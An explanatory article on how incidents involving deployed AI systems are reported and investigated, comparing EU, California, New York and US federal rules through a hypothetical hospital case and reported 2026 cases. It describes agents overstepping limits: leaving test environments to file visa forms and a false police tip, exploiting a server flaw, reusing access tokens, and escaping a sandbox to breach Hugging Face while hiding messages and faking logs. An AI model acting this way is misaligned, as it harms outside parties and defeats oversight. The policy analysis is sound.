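# Incident Reporting and Investigation for Deployed AI Systems

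## How a report from the field becomes a change to the system

Incident reporting and investigation is how organisations and governments learn that a deployed AI system has caused or nearly caused harm, find out why, and change the system or the rules for its use. It complements testing before release, which can only look for failures that someone has thought of. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) lists emergent behaviour, attacks and unforeseen uses among the causes of failures that pre-release tests miss.

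BSI, the British standards body, commissioned a survey of 1,287 business leaders in nine countries in August 2026. Mynavi News' *BSI、日本企業の74%が過去1年にAIの不具合を経験したとする調査レポートを公開* (2026) reports that 75% had an AI failure at their company in the past year, while 47% had a process for managing AI incidents. BSI sells certification for AI management, and its definition of failure ranges from a chatbot's wrong answer to an agent that does not work as intended, so the 75% is a poor measure of serious harm. Of the companies with failures, 28% reported an effect on safety.

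### The basic terms

In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI assistant to draft discharge instructions, which list a patient's medicines and doses and the signs that call for a return visit. A software company supplies the assistant and runs it on a language model from a large AI developer. Both companies are providers, and the hospital is the deployer because it uses the system.

The software company's engineers assumed that a nurse would read each draft before the hospital sent it. This is a design assumption, which is something the designers believed about the system, its users or its surroundings that must be true for the system to be safe. A requirement is a checkable statement of what the system, or the people running it, must or must never do, such as "the software sends no sheet until a nurse has approved it". A nurse with thirty discharges on one shift can press the approval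 button without reading the draft, in which case the software meets its requirement even though the design assumption is false.

Suppose a draft gives a dose that the doctor lowered two days earlier, nobody notices, and the patient takes too much. That is an incident, an event in which an AI system's behaviour or failure led to harm or crossed a limit on what the system may do. If a pharmacist catches the dose in time, it is a near miss, an event that caused no incident but could foreseeably have done so. An anomaly is any behaviour, harmful or not, that departs from what designers or operators expected, such as the assistant adding sensible exercise advice that nobody had asked for.

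Sources differ on whether a near miss is a kind of incident. The World Health Organization's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) and Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) both treat it as one. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices for AI developers that keep the two separate (summarised in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*). Separate terms are useful because a law can cover incidents but not near misses.

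An incident does not have to injure anyone. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes Anthropic's test of one of its models on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, but the model had left the environment its operators meant it to stay in.

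That model was an agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. The hospital assistant would be one too if it also looked up the medication list, booked the follow-up appointment and sent the sheet. A transcript is the stored record of a system's inputs, outputs and tool use, plus its written reasoning if the operator keeps it. For the wrong dose, the transcript would show whether the doctor's correction reached the assistant.

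In *AI Incident Management*, slides for a workshop at the US standards agency NIST, Raunak and Cihon (2026) distinguish attacks on AI systems, such as the theft of a model, where AI is the object, from misuse or malfunction, where AI is the subject. The wrong dose is a malfunction. A single event can be both, for example when a malfunctioning agent breaks into someone else's computers.

### From event to changed requirement

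Eight links connect an event in the field to a safer system.

| Link | What happens | Who usually acts |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The system causes harm, nearly does so, or behaves unexpectedly | The system and the people using it |
| Noticing | A person or an automatic monitor detects the event | Users, staff, providers, outside parties who suffer the harm |
| Report | Whoever noticed informs someone able to act | Users and staff to the deployer; deployer to provider; either to a regulator |
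| Sorting | The recipient ranks the report by severity | Deployer, provider or regulator |
| Investigation | Investigators reconstruct the event and look for contributing factors | Provider, deployer, sometimes a regulator or independent body |
| Finding | Investigators set out the causes, including any false design assumption | The same investigators |
| Changed requirement | The organisation in charge revises what the system or its operators must do | Provider or deployer; a regulator for a whole industry |
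| Check | Someone tests whether the change works in use | Provider or deployer, with or without outside review |

Incident response overlaps with this chain, but its aim is to stop harm that is under way. For example, the hospital withdraws the sheet and phones the patient. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an association of AI developers, warns that people often use "incident response", "incident reporting" and "information sharing" interchangeably, and that mechanisms designed without distinguishing them may suit none of the three. The US agencies' practices put reporting last, after prepare, detect, respond and recover, whereas it comes near the start of the work to prevent the next incident.

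Providers detect many problems automatically. Fast classifiers screen the model's inputs and outputs, slower ones re-examine what the fast ones flagged, and offline monitors check the logs periodically. People still report many of the others. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of production incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which humans reported 38.3% of the incidents. The share may well be higher for errors like the hospital's, because a general-purpose filter is unlikely to flag a wrong but plausible dose of the right drug.

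Sometimes the party harmed by an incident is the first to report it. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had breached its systems, and five days later OpenAI explained that its own models were behind the attack (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Other incidents go unreported for weeks. An Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. According to Hoefer, the company detected it in late September and notified the department in early October.

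People tend to report a problem to whoever is nearest. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll on faulty consumer products in which 81% of consumers who had a problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. A patient given the wrong dose would presumably call the ward. The software company would hear of it only if the hospital passed the report on, and the developer of the underlying model only if the software company then did the same.

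A reporting threshold, the severity or type of event above which a report is compulsory, filters some events before anyone has to report them. The Frontier Model Forum argues that reporting should stay voluntary for many anomalies and near misses, because an overly broad duty could discourage people from sharing early warnings. The developers it represents would bear that duty, so they have an interest in a high threshold. Still, the volume of reports is a problem. *To Err Is Human*, a 2000 study of medical error by the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, found that New York's hospital programme received about 20,000 reports a year, while Colorado's had received 17 in its first two years. Few states combined their reports to look for trends, and many blamed a lack of resources.

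An incident report seldom establishes the cause. The World Health Organization notes that many health systems rely on the first account by a member of staff, so the cause is a matter of local opinion. An investigation looks for contributing factors, conditions without which the incident would have been less likely or less severe. For example, an AI assistant may have read an outdated medication list while the ward was short of nurses. Published accounts of AI incidents rarely include this much detail. The security company Manifold compiled 59 public incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that 24% of the disclosures fully gave the root cause and 12% the exact model and version. Companies may know more than they publish, but other deployers can learn only from what is public.

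A finding becomes a corrective action when someone owns the change and has a way to check that it works. Health services often stop short of this. The World Health Organization classes new guidelines, one-off training and alerts as weak ways to change practice, and a memo reminding nurses to read the drafts would fall in the same class. The US agencies recommend that, before restarting an agent, operators confirm that monitors, logging and shutdown mechanisms work, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. This check shows that the safeguards work, but operators need data from use to tell whether the failure has become rarer.

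### Learning and holding to account

Incident reporting serves to prevent the same thing from happening again and to hold someone accountable for what happened. These purposes call for different arrangements. The Institute of Medicine judged them compatible in principle but hard to satisfy together in practice. State regulators with the power to impose fines ran the accountability schemes it examined, which were mostly mandatory and covered deaths and serious injuries. The schemes for learning were voluntary, usually confidential, and focused on near misses and minor harm.

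A candid report is also evidence against its author. If the nurse in the hospital case wrote, "I stopped reading the drafts in March because they were always right," no other sentence in the file would be as useful to an investigator, because it shows that the design assumption had failed months before the patient came to harm. The nurse could also lose their job over it. Companies face the same problem on a larger scale. Hoefer points out that a frank incident report may lay out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. A company's lawyers are therefore likely to advise it to say less.

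Wei and Heim find that this is why few systems pursue both goals. A voluntary scheme will receive few reports if they go straight to an agency that can issue fines. The Institute of Medicine recommended two separate systems, with legal protection for the voluntary reports.

Accountability can still improve safety. Wei and Heim cite research that found that US laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general were associated with 10.1% fewer consumer complaints of identity theft on average, possibly because the prospect of exposure deterred careless practice. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *World Patient Safety Day 2019* (2019) argues that British health services are more likely to improve after a serious incident when learning and accountability go together. This conflicts less than it may seem to with the case for separating the two, because the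 ombudsman is concerned with organisations that neither answered for a failure nor learned from it, while the case for separation concerns what happens to an individual's candid statement. A hospital can owe the public an account of a death while the law shields the nurse's report from use in a disciplinary hearing. People still disagree about how far a company deserves similar protection, given that it may have profited from the risk. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a think tank's policy brief of September 2026, recommends testing such protection through pilot safe harbours, which are legal promises that a timely and candid report will not be used, or not fully used, to punish the reporter.

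### Why AI systems are harder to investigate

AI failures can be harder to reproduce than mechanical ones, which an investigator can often repeat by testing the part on a bench. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 raised the difficulty that AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a model that gave the wrong dose for a patient can give the right one when an investigator runs the same file again.

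Rare errors are hard to reproduce by rerunning a case. Suppose that, for a given file, the assistant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the dose wrong in each draft, independently of the others. An investigator who reruns the file 100 times has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of seeing no error, and would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. For the same reason, 100 clean drafts after a fix are only weak evidence that it worked, since there was already a 90% chance of getting them without the fix. Yet if other files have the same error rate, the error would occur about once every five days at a hospital with 200 discharges a day.

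The system may also have changed by the time anyone investigates. Providers replace model versions and adjust a model's standing instructions, and deployers edit their templates. In Manifold's collection, the median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days. The US agencies therefore recommend that operators preserve model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and the environments in which the model ran, as needed for an investigation.

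One model serves many deployers, so the evidence of a fault is scattered among them. Forty hospitals might each see a single wrong dose and treat it as an isolated error. Only a provider that received all forty reports could see the pattern. The hospital cannot inspect the model, and a reseller or cloud company may hold the records it needs. Participants at the NIST workshop wanted contracts to include audit rights and duties to notify. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether to count one model's failure across many deployments as one incident or many.

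Finally, a language model's behaviour comes from training on vast amounts of text. When it uses an old dose, an engineer can't find, correct and test the line of code responsible, as they often could in conventional software. Wei and Heim contrast security flaws, which developers can patch, with AI safety failures, which are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model itself. Many corrective actions therefore change what surrounds the model, for instance by having ordinary software compare each dose with the current prescription. According to NIST's report on the workshop, which MeriTalk quotes, response procedures designed for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI.

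These difficulties do not arise in every case. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* notes that Anthropic blamed the incidents it disclosed in 2026 mainly on operational failures and faults in the software that ran its models. Some test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with a partner, even though the models' instructions described an offline simulation. Standard accident investigation can find this kind of mistake.

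### Origins

Most of the methods come from aviation. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but has no power to regulate, and since 1975 NASA has run a confidential system that collects reports from aviation staff. Anaesthetists applied some of these methods in the 1980s, but in 2000 the Institute of Medicine found that they were only beginning to spread through the rest of health care.

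Public databases of AI incidents appeared around 2020. The AI Incident Database, which takes submissions from the public, listed 1,697 incidents by September 2026. These databases made the problem visible, but Wei and Heim find that they often lack the detail needed to learn from incidents. Governments then began to impose legal duties. China required providers of generative AI to report illegal content from August 2023, and as of July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argued for a reporting system open to both developers and users. California passed a reporting law later that year, and New York adopted a similar one. In November 2026, Australia's government agreed to consider mandatory notification after an OpenAI agent gained access to data from a government agency, according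 to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. Coverage is still limited. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) records 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting serious incidents, and 78 confirmed absences.

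## Which events must be reported, to whom and by when

If the hospital assistant from the previous section put an outdated dose on a discharge sheet in California, the state's AI law would probably not require anyone to report it, even if the patient died. In the European Union, the software company might have to report it, though perhaps under medical device rules rather than the AI Act. Each law defines a reportable event differently. Legislators wrote most of these definitions before 2026, when agents under test began accessing other organisations' systems without permission.

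### The OECD's definitions

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, published the broadest definition in 2024. An "AI incident" is an event, or a series of them, in which harm results directly or indirectly from the way people develop or use "one or more AI systems", or from a malfunction in them. The harm can be injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal protections, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An "AI hazard" is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. The term covers more than near misses. For example, a hospital that switched off its dose checks would create a hazard before the first wrong dose.

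These definitions exist so that countries can count the same things, and they don't require anyone to report anything. They still have some influence on the law. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice about its draft reporting guidance, lists alignment with the OECD's incident monitor and reporting framework among the guidance's aims.

### The European Union

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes AI for hiring, credit scoring and policing, to report serious incidents. Article 3(49) defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

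The provider must report an incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred. The report is due as soon as the provider has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. For a death, the limit is ten days, and the provider must report even if it only suspects that the system caused the death. The limit is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and for a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that affects people in several member states. To meet a deadline, the provider can send an incomplete report and complete it later.

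After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before informing the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. It must also notify the Commission of the incident immediately, whether or not it has taken action.

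Article 73 makes an exception if the discharge assistant counts as a medical device. The software company then reports only breaches of fundamental rights to the AI authorities, and it reports a wrong dose through the older system for medical devices. A similar exception covers providers in other sectors that already have equivalent reporting duties.

Under the Act's original timetable, these requirements apply from 2 August 2026, but the start date is now less clear. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules that define high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to those dates. Article 73 depends on the high-risk category, so it has almost nothing to apply to while those rules are postponed. The Commission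 also missed the Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for issuing guidance. It published a draft with a reporting template on 26 September and took comments until 7 November.

A separate duty covers the most capable general-purpose models, those that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Since August 2025 Article 55 has required their providers to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act does not say how many days that is. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can sign to show that they comply, does set limits:

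- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

Signatories must also update the AI Office at least every four weeks while a case is open and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

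### California and New York

California, like the European Union, mandates AI incident reports. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. China's duty to report illegal content predates SB 53. SB 53 applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It therefore covers the large developer behind the hospital assistant's language model, but not the hospital and probably not the software company.

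Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident". The text of the law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, recognises four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
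- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour

"Catastrophic risk" here requires the prospect of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. A model could give thousands of patients the wrong dose without meeting the definition, because careless dosing is not one of the listed acts.

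The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use of a model was involved. Developers send reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), whose web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a confidential portal. The public can also use the portal, so the hospital's nurse could file a report voluntarily.

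The office largely decides what happens after a report is filed. It must review developers' reports, may review those from the public, and may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Unlike the European rules, the statute does not require developers to investigate each reported incident or the office to act within seven days. Large developers must write and publish their own framework describing how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents.

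New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. From 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect, developers will have to report safety incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred.

The bill that New York's legislature first passed had a wider definition than California's SB 53. Its "safety incident" included a frontier model acting autonomously without a user's request, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Amendments brought the law much closer to SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the New York and Illinois frameworks as inspired by it. New York's deadline is much shorter than California's, but it now applies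 to a similarly small set of events.

### The US federal government

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published voluntary practices that define an incident by what the agent did, with no minimum level of harm. A "control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or keep it under human oversight. A "control near-miss" requires that the risk of a control incident was imminent or reasonably foreseeable. The examples National Law Review gives from the document include unauthorised messages to outsiders, financial transactions and operation of physical machinery.

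The agencies ask operators to notify anyone whose systems an agent has compromised, meet any legal duties, and then share details of control incidents and near misses with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. These voluntary reports should focus on the unsanctioned actions and their explanation. The practices set no deadline for reports to government, but they call for sharing details with the public "as early as feasible" where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA.

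MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its general guide to incident response. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

A week before the agencies published, the White House had made a blunter demand. On 9 October its Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that oversees AI development and safety, announced that companies must immediately disclose incidents, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent a repetition. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), an article in a partisan outlet, quotes the statement that this process "is not optional" and notes that the statement specified no penalty for not reporting. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted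 Fake Tip To Police* describes the demand as a requirement to notify affected parties and address security incidents. A few days later the unit asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a reporting process, according to Hoefer. Developers that want good relations with the government have reason to comply, but there is no published definition of "incident", "immediately" or the consequences of not reporting.

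| Rule | Reportable event | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Contents | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (start probably postponed) | Serious incident involving a high-risk system on the EU market | Provider to national market surveillance authority | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | Draft Commission template; first report may be incomplete | Take appropriate measures within 7 days; notify the Commission |
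| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Signatory to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from awareness | Events, harm, model, causes and response, with later updates | No fixed steps in the Code |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer to Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if life is in imminent danger | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, whether internal use | Review it; publish anonymised annual totals from 2027 |
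| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Safety incident, close to California's definition | Large frontier developer to new office in Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | Similar to California's | Issue annual reports |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Control incident or near miss | Operator, voluntarily, to centres at NIST and the NSA | None for reports to government | Unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them | Nothing |
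| Super Intelligence Force | Incidents involving advanced models; no published definition | Developer to federal officials and affected parties | "Immediately" | Not yet set | Not yet set |

### The visa forms

Anthropic's report of 9 October 2026 on unintended actions by its models includes several borderline cases. The company began reviewing transcripts of cybersecurity tests in July, then extended the review to a much wider range of transcripts in which a model could have reached the internet. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, one model got an error from a university's public analysis tool and found a script on the server that would return any file. The model read the script's code and exploited a flaw in it to run commands and finish its calculations. Another took access tokens from a settings file that a local government's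 property map sends to every browser, and used them to query data that normally costs money. Several models used free link shorteners to get around a length limit in their tools for fetching web pages.

Anthropic describes most of this as persistence, meaning that a model works around a restriction instead of stopping. It judged the real-world impact minimal, but HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* reports that the company has cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

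The 20 visa applications belong to the same group, but sources disagree on their dates. PJ Media, citing a State Department official, dates 19 to August 2025 and one to May 2026. HuffPost Greece reports one in May and 19 in August 2026, and Hoefer also gives May and August. If the official's dates are right, most of the forms went unnoticed for more than a year. PJ Media also says that Anthropic's report did not name the agency when it described the practice form that failed to load, so the link between that account and the department's 20 forms comes from outside the report.

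None of the statutes required anyone to report the visa forms. Article 73 covers systems on the market, and this model was being tested. SB 53 covers only incidents that involve injury, catastrophe or deception of the developer, and an incomplete visa form involves none of these. The episode is at most a hazard under the OECD's terms. Hoefer argues that it closely matches the federal guidance's definition of a control incident, which does not require harm to anyone outside the developer. But that guidance is voluntary and came out a week after Anthropic's disclosure.

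A second set of forms in the report is a borderline case even under that definition. Anthropic had asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to fill in a form and stop before the final submission. The model submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page, according to Search Engine Journal. This looks like a misunderstanding of the web page rather than an attempt to get around a restriction. The federal definition does not depend on why the model submitted the form, so the mistake would count if it was "significant", a term operators have considerable room to interpret.

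### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test of their hacking ability and were apparently looking for the answers. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office added the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

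This is clearly right for three of the four kinds of critical safety incident. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets.

The fourth kind, deception of the developer, is harder to dismiss. The statute has no general exclusion for safety evaluations, although KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* partly attributes the result to an exclusion for the kind OpenAI was running. The law exempts deception only where the evaluation was designed to elicit "this behavior", and OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking. The evaluation group METR found that some of the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their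 own activity logs, which looks a lot like deception that subverts monitoring. METR published this in late August, after Snow had spoken. The remaining question would be whether the conduct demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Reasonable lawyers could disagree about that, which gives a company that would rather not report plenty of room to decide that it need not.

Europe's Code of Practice requires providers to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, so the result there might have been different. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a public name and version, while OpenAI described another as a more capable pre-release model. A provider's duty to report may therefore depend on what each model did.

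California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under public nuisance and unfair competition law. Its complaint says that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these allegations. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK puts the number of publicly reported cases at 27 and cautions that the higher figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI's response that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. If the figures are correct, the public did not know about two-thirds or so of the events, and because they fell below the reporting threshold, the attorney general had to investigate to obtain the total.

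State officials had already begun to reconsider the threshold. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered proposals for extending the reporting duty to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, an expert panel recommended that the state widen the duty and cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports. Neither change is law, and legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December.

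OpenAI has also asked for a stricter SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal that developers must monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would cover another incident like the one at Hugging Face, but probably not the visa forms or the Philadelphia tip, because a form that anyone can submit has no security control to bypass. As quoted, the proposal also requires only monitoring and doesn't specify what the company must then report.

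A broader definition would give the state office more reports to read. *Trust but Verify* lists how to triage incident information among the choices California still has to make. A workable compromise might be to require prompt individual reports of events that reach an outside party, and a periodic count of the rest. According to a TechRadar opinion piece by a security company's executive, four developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of incidents between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. Even if the true total were several times higher, one office could handle it.

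### A chatbot and a suicide

Suppose a man talks to a general-purpose chatbot about suicide for several weeks, the chatbot encourages him, and he kills himself. Under the OECD's definition, this is an AI incident if the conversations contributed to his death, because the definition includes harm that follows "indirectly". The regulators' definitions are less consistent on whether such a case counts.

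If a user died after a general-purpose chatbot gave them a terrible answer, Article 73 of the EU AI Act would probably not apply, because such a chatbot is not in itself a high-risk system. The Code of Practice might apply if the underlying model poses systemic risk, and the model's provider would then have ten days to report. In California, the case would have to count as "loss of control of a frontier model causing death" under SB 53. The law doesn't define loss of control, but the usual meaning doesn't cover a chatbot that gives a terrible answer while running where its developer put it. One death is also far below the bar for catastrophic risk. The federal guidance is about agents that take uninstructed actions, so it fits a conversation badly too. From July 2027, SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, will require operators to report each year how often they referred users to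 crisis services, but a death would not appear in that count.

The case also shows why the standard of proof for causation matters. Suicide usually has several contributing factors, so a company that waited for proof that its chatbot contributed to a death would seldom report. The European text therefore requires only a suspected causal link when someone has died. This low standard will produce some reports about deaths in which the chatbot played no part, but investigators can close those, whereas they can't investigate a death that the company never reported.

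### Harm from several systems together

In the hospital example, the assistant might draft an outdated dose, and the pharmacy's own AI system, which should have flagged it, might pass the prescription. Neither error alone would have hurt the patient.

The OECD's phrase "one or more AI systems" explicitly covers harm involving two systems. The European definition covers an incident that an AI system "directly or indirectly" causes, so on a natural reading both providers would have to report if both systems were high-risk. Each might still conclude that the other's system was the cause. This should be less likely because a reasonable likelihood of a causal link is enough to require a report, but each provider sees only part of the evidence. SB 53 excludes harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute". The developer initially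 makes that judgement, with little information about the other software.

A fault spread over many sites raises the opposite problem of how to add up small harms. California's threshold of more than 50 people applies to a "single incident". If a model used at 40 companies harms two people at each, it harms 80 people in total, but SB 53 has no rule for deciding whether this is one incident or 40. The federal definition avoids the problem only for agents that act together, since "one or more" agents can produce one control incident. That fits the Hugging Face case, which involved hundreds of agents.

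### An agent misled by an attacker

Attackers can hide instructions in a web page or an email so that an agent reads and obeys them, a technique called prompt injection. Suppose an agent at a bank reads such an email and transfers money to a stranger. The three federal agencies' definition of "uninstructed" excludes actions directed by "any adversarial source", and National Law Review explains that they treat the transfer as instructed. The transfer is therefore not a control incident, but it may well be a cybersecurity incident, which is subject to other reporting duties.

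The exclusion makes sense because an agent that breaks a rule on its own initiative needs a different remedy from one that a criminal has tricked. Hoefer defends it by arguing that these are very different events that can produce similar headlines. Mixing the two kinds of report would also make the collection less useful for learning how models behave when nobody is attacking them. TechRadar considers the exclusion a blind spot because it makes the guidance less helpful to companies that may become victims.

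The larger difficulty is practical: under a definition that depends on the cause, the operator must finish part of the investigation before it knows which kind of report to make. At first the bank knows only that its agent sent money to a stranger. Finding the hidden instruction may take days of work on the transcript, and may be impossible if the email has disappeared. Definitions based on the result, such as the European one, are easier to apply on the first day. The agencies could keep their distinction and remove most of the problem by accepting reports of incidents whose cause is unknown and classifying them later.

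### Tests and internal use

Most of the cases above occurred while developers were testing their own models or using them internally, but Article 73 covers systems that a provider has placed on the EU market. An agent with internet access can harm outsiders before anyone has sold it or put it to use. The article's drafters could reasonably assume that systems would not do this, and that is still a fair assumption for a hiring tool.

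SB 53 does better here because its definition of a critical safety incident does not require public release, and the report form includes a question about whether internal use was involved. Large frontier developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. The visa forms and the Hugging Face breach therefore fell outside the law because of its severity threshold, not because they happened in tests.

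According to The Vanguard USA, the federal practices are aimed mainly at organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, particularly agents with reduced safeguards before release, though they may also apply to deployers. They offer little to a hospital whose agent books the wrong follow-up appointment for a patient, and state laws don't fill this gap because they were written for catastrophes.

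### The three clocks

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police site that collects tips on unsolved murders. The model submitted a tip saying the sender recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information, but did not prohibit submitting forms. According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic concluded from the transcript that the model was producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone. The site's filter marked the tip as spam, and no investigator saw it.

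Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. It published its report on 9 October, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*. The police called the delay unacceptable. It consists of three separate intervals:

- from occurrence to detection, 72 days
- from detection to notice, 9 days
- from notice to publication, 2 days

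Reporting deadlines affect only the second interval, from discovery to notice. SB 53's 15 days run from discovery, so if the tip had been a critical safety incident, Anthropic would have had until 13 October and met the deadline with six days to spare. The proposed 48 hours would have required a report by 30 September, a week before the police heard. That would have cut the time between the tip and the notice from 81 days to 74, and even a requirement to report immediately would not have shortened the 72 days before discovery.

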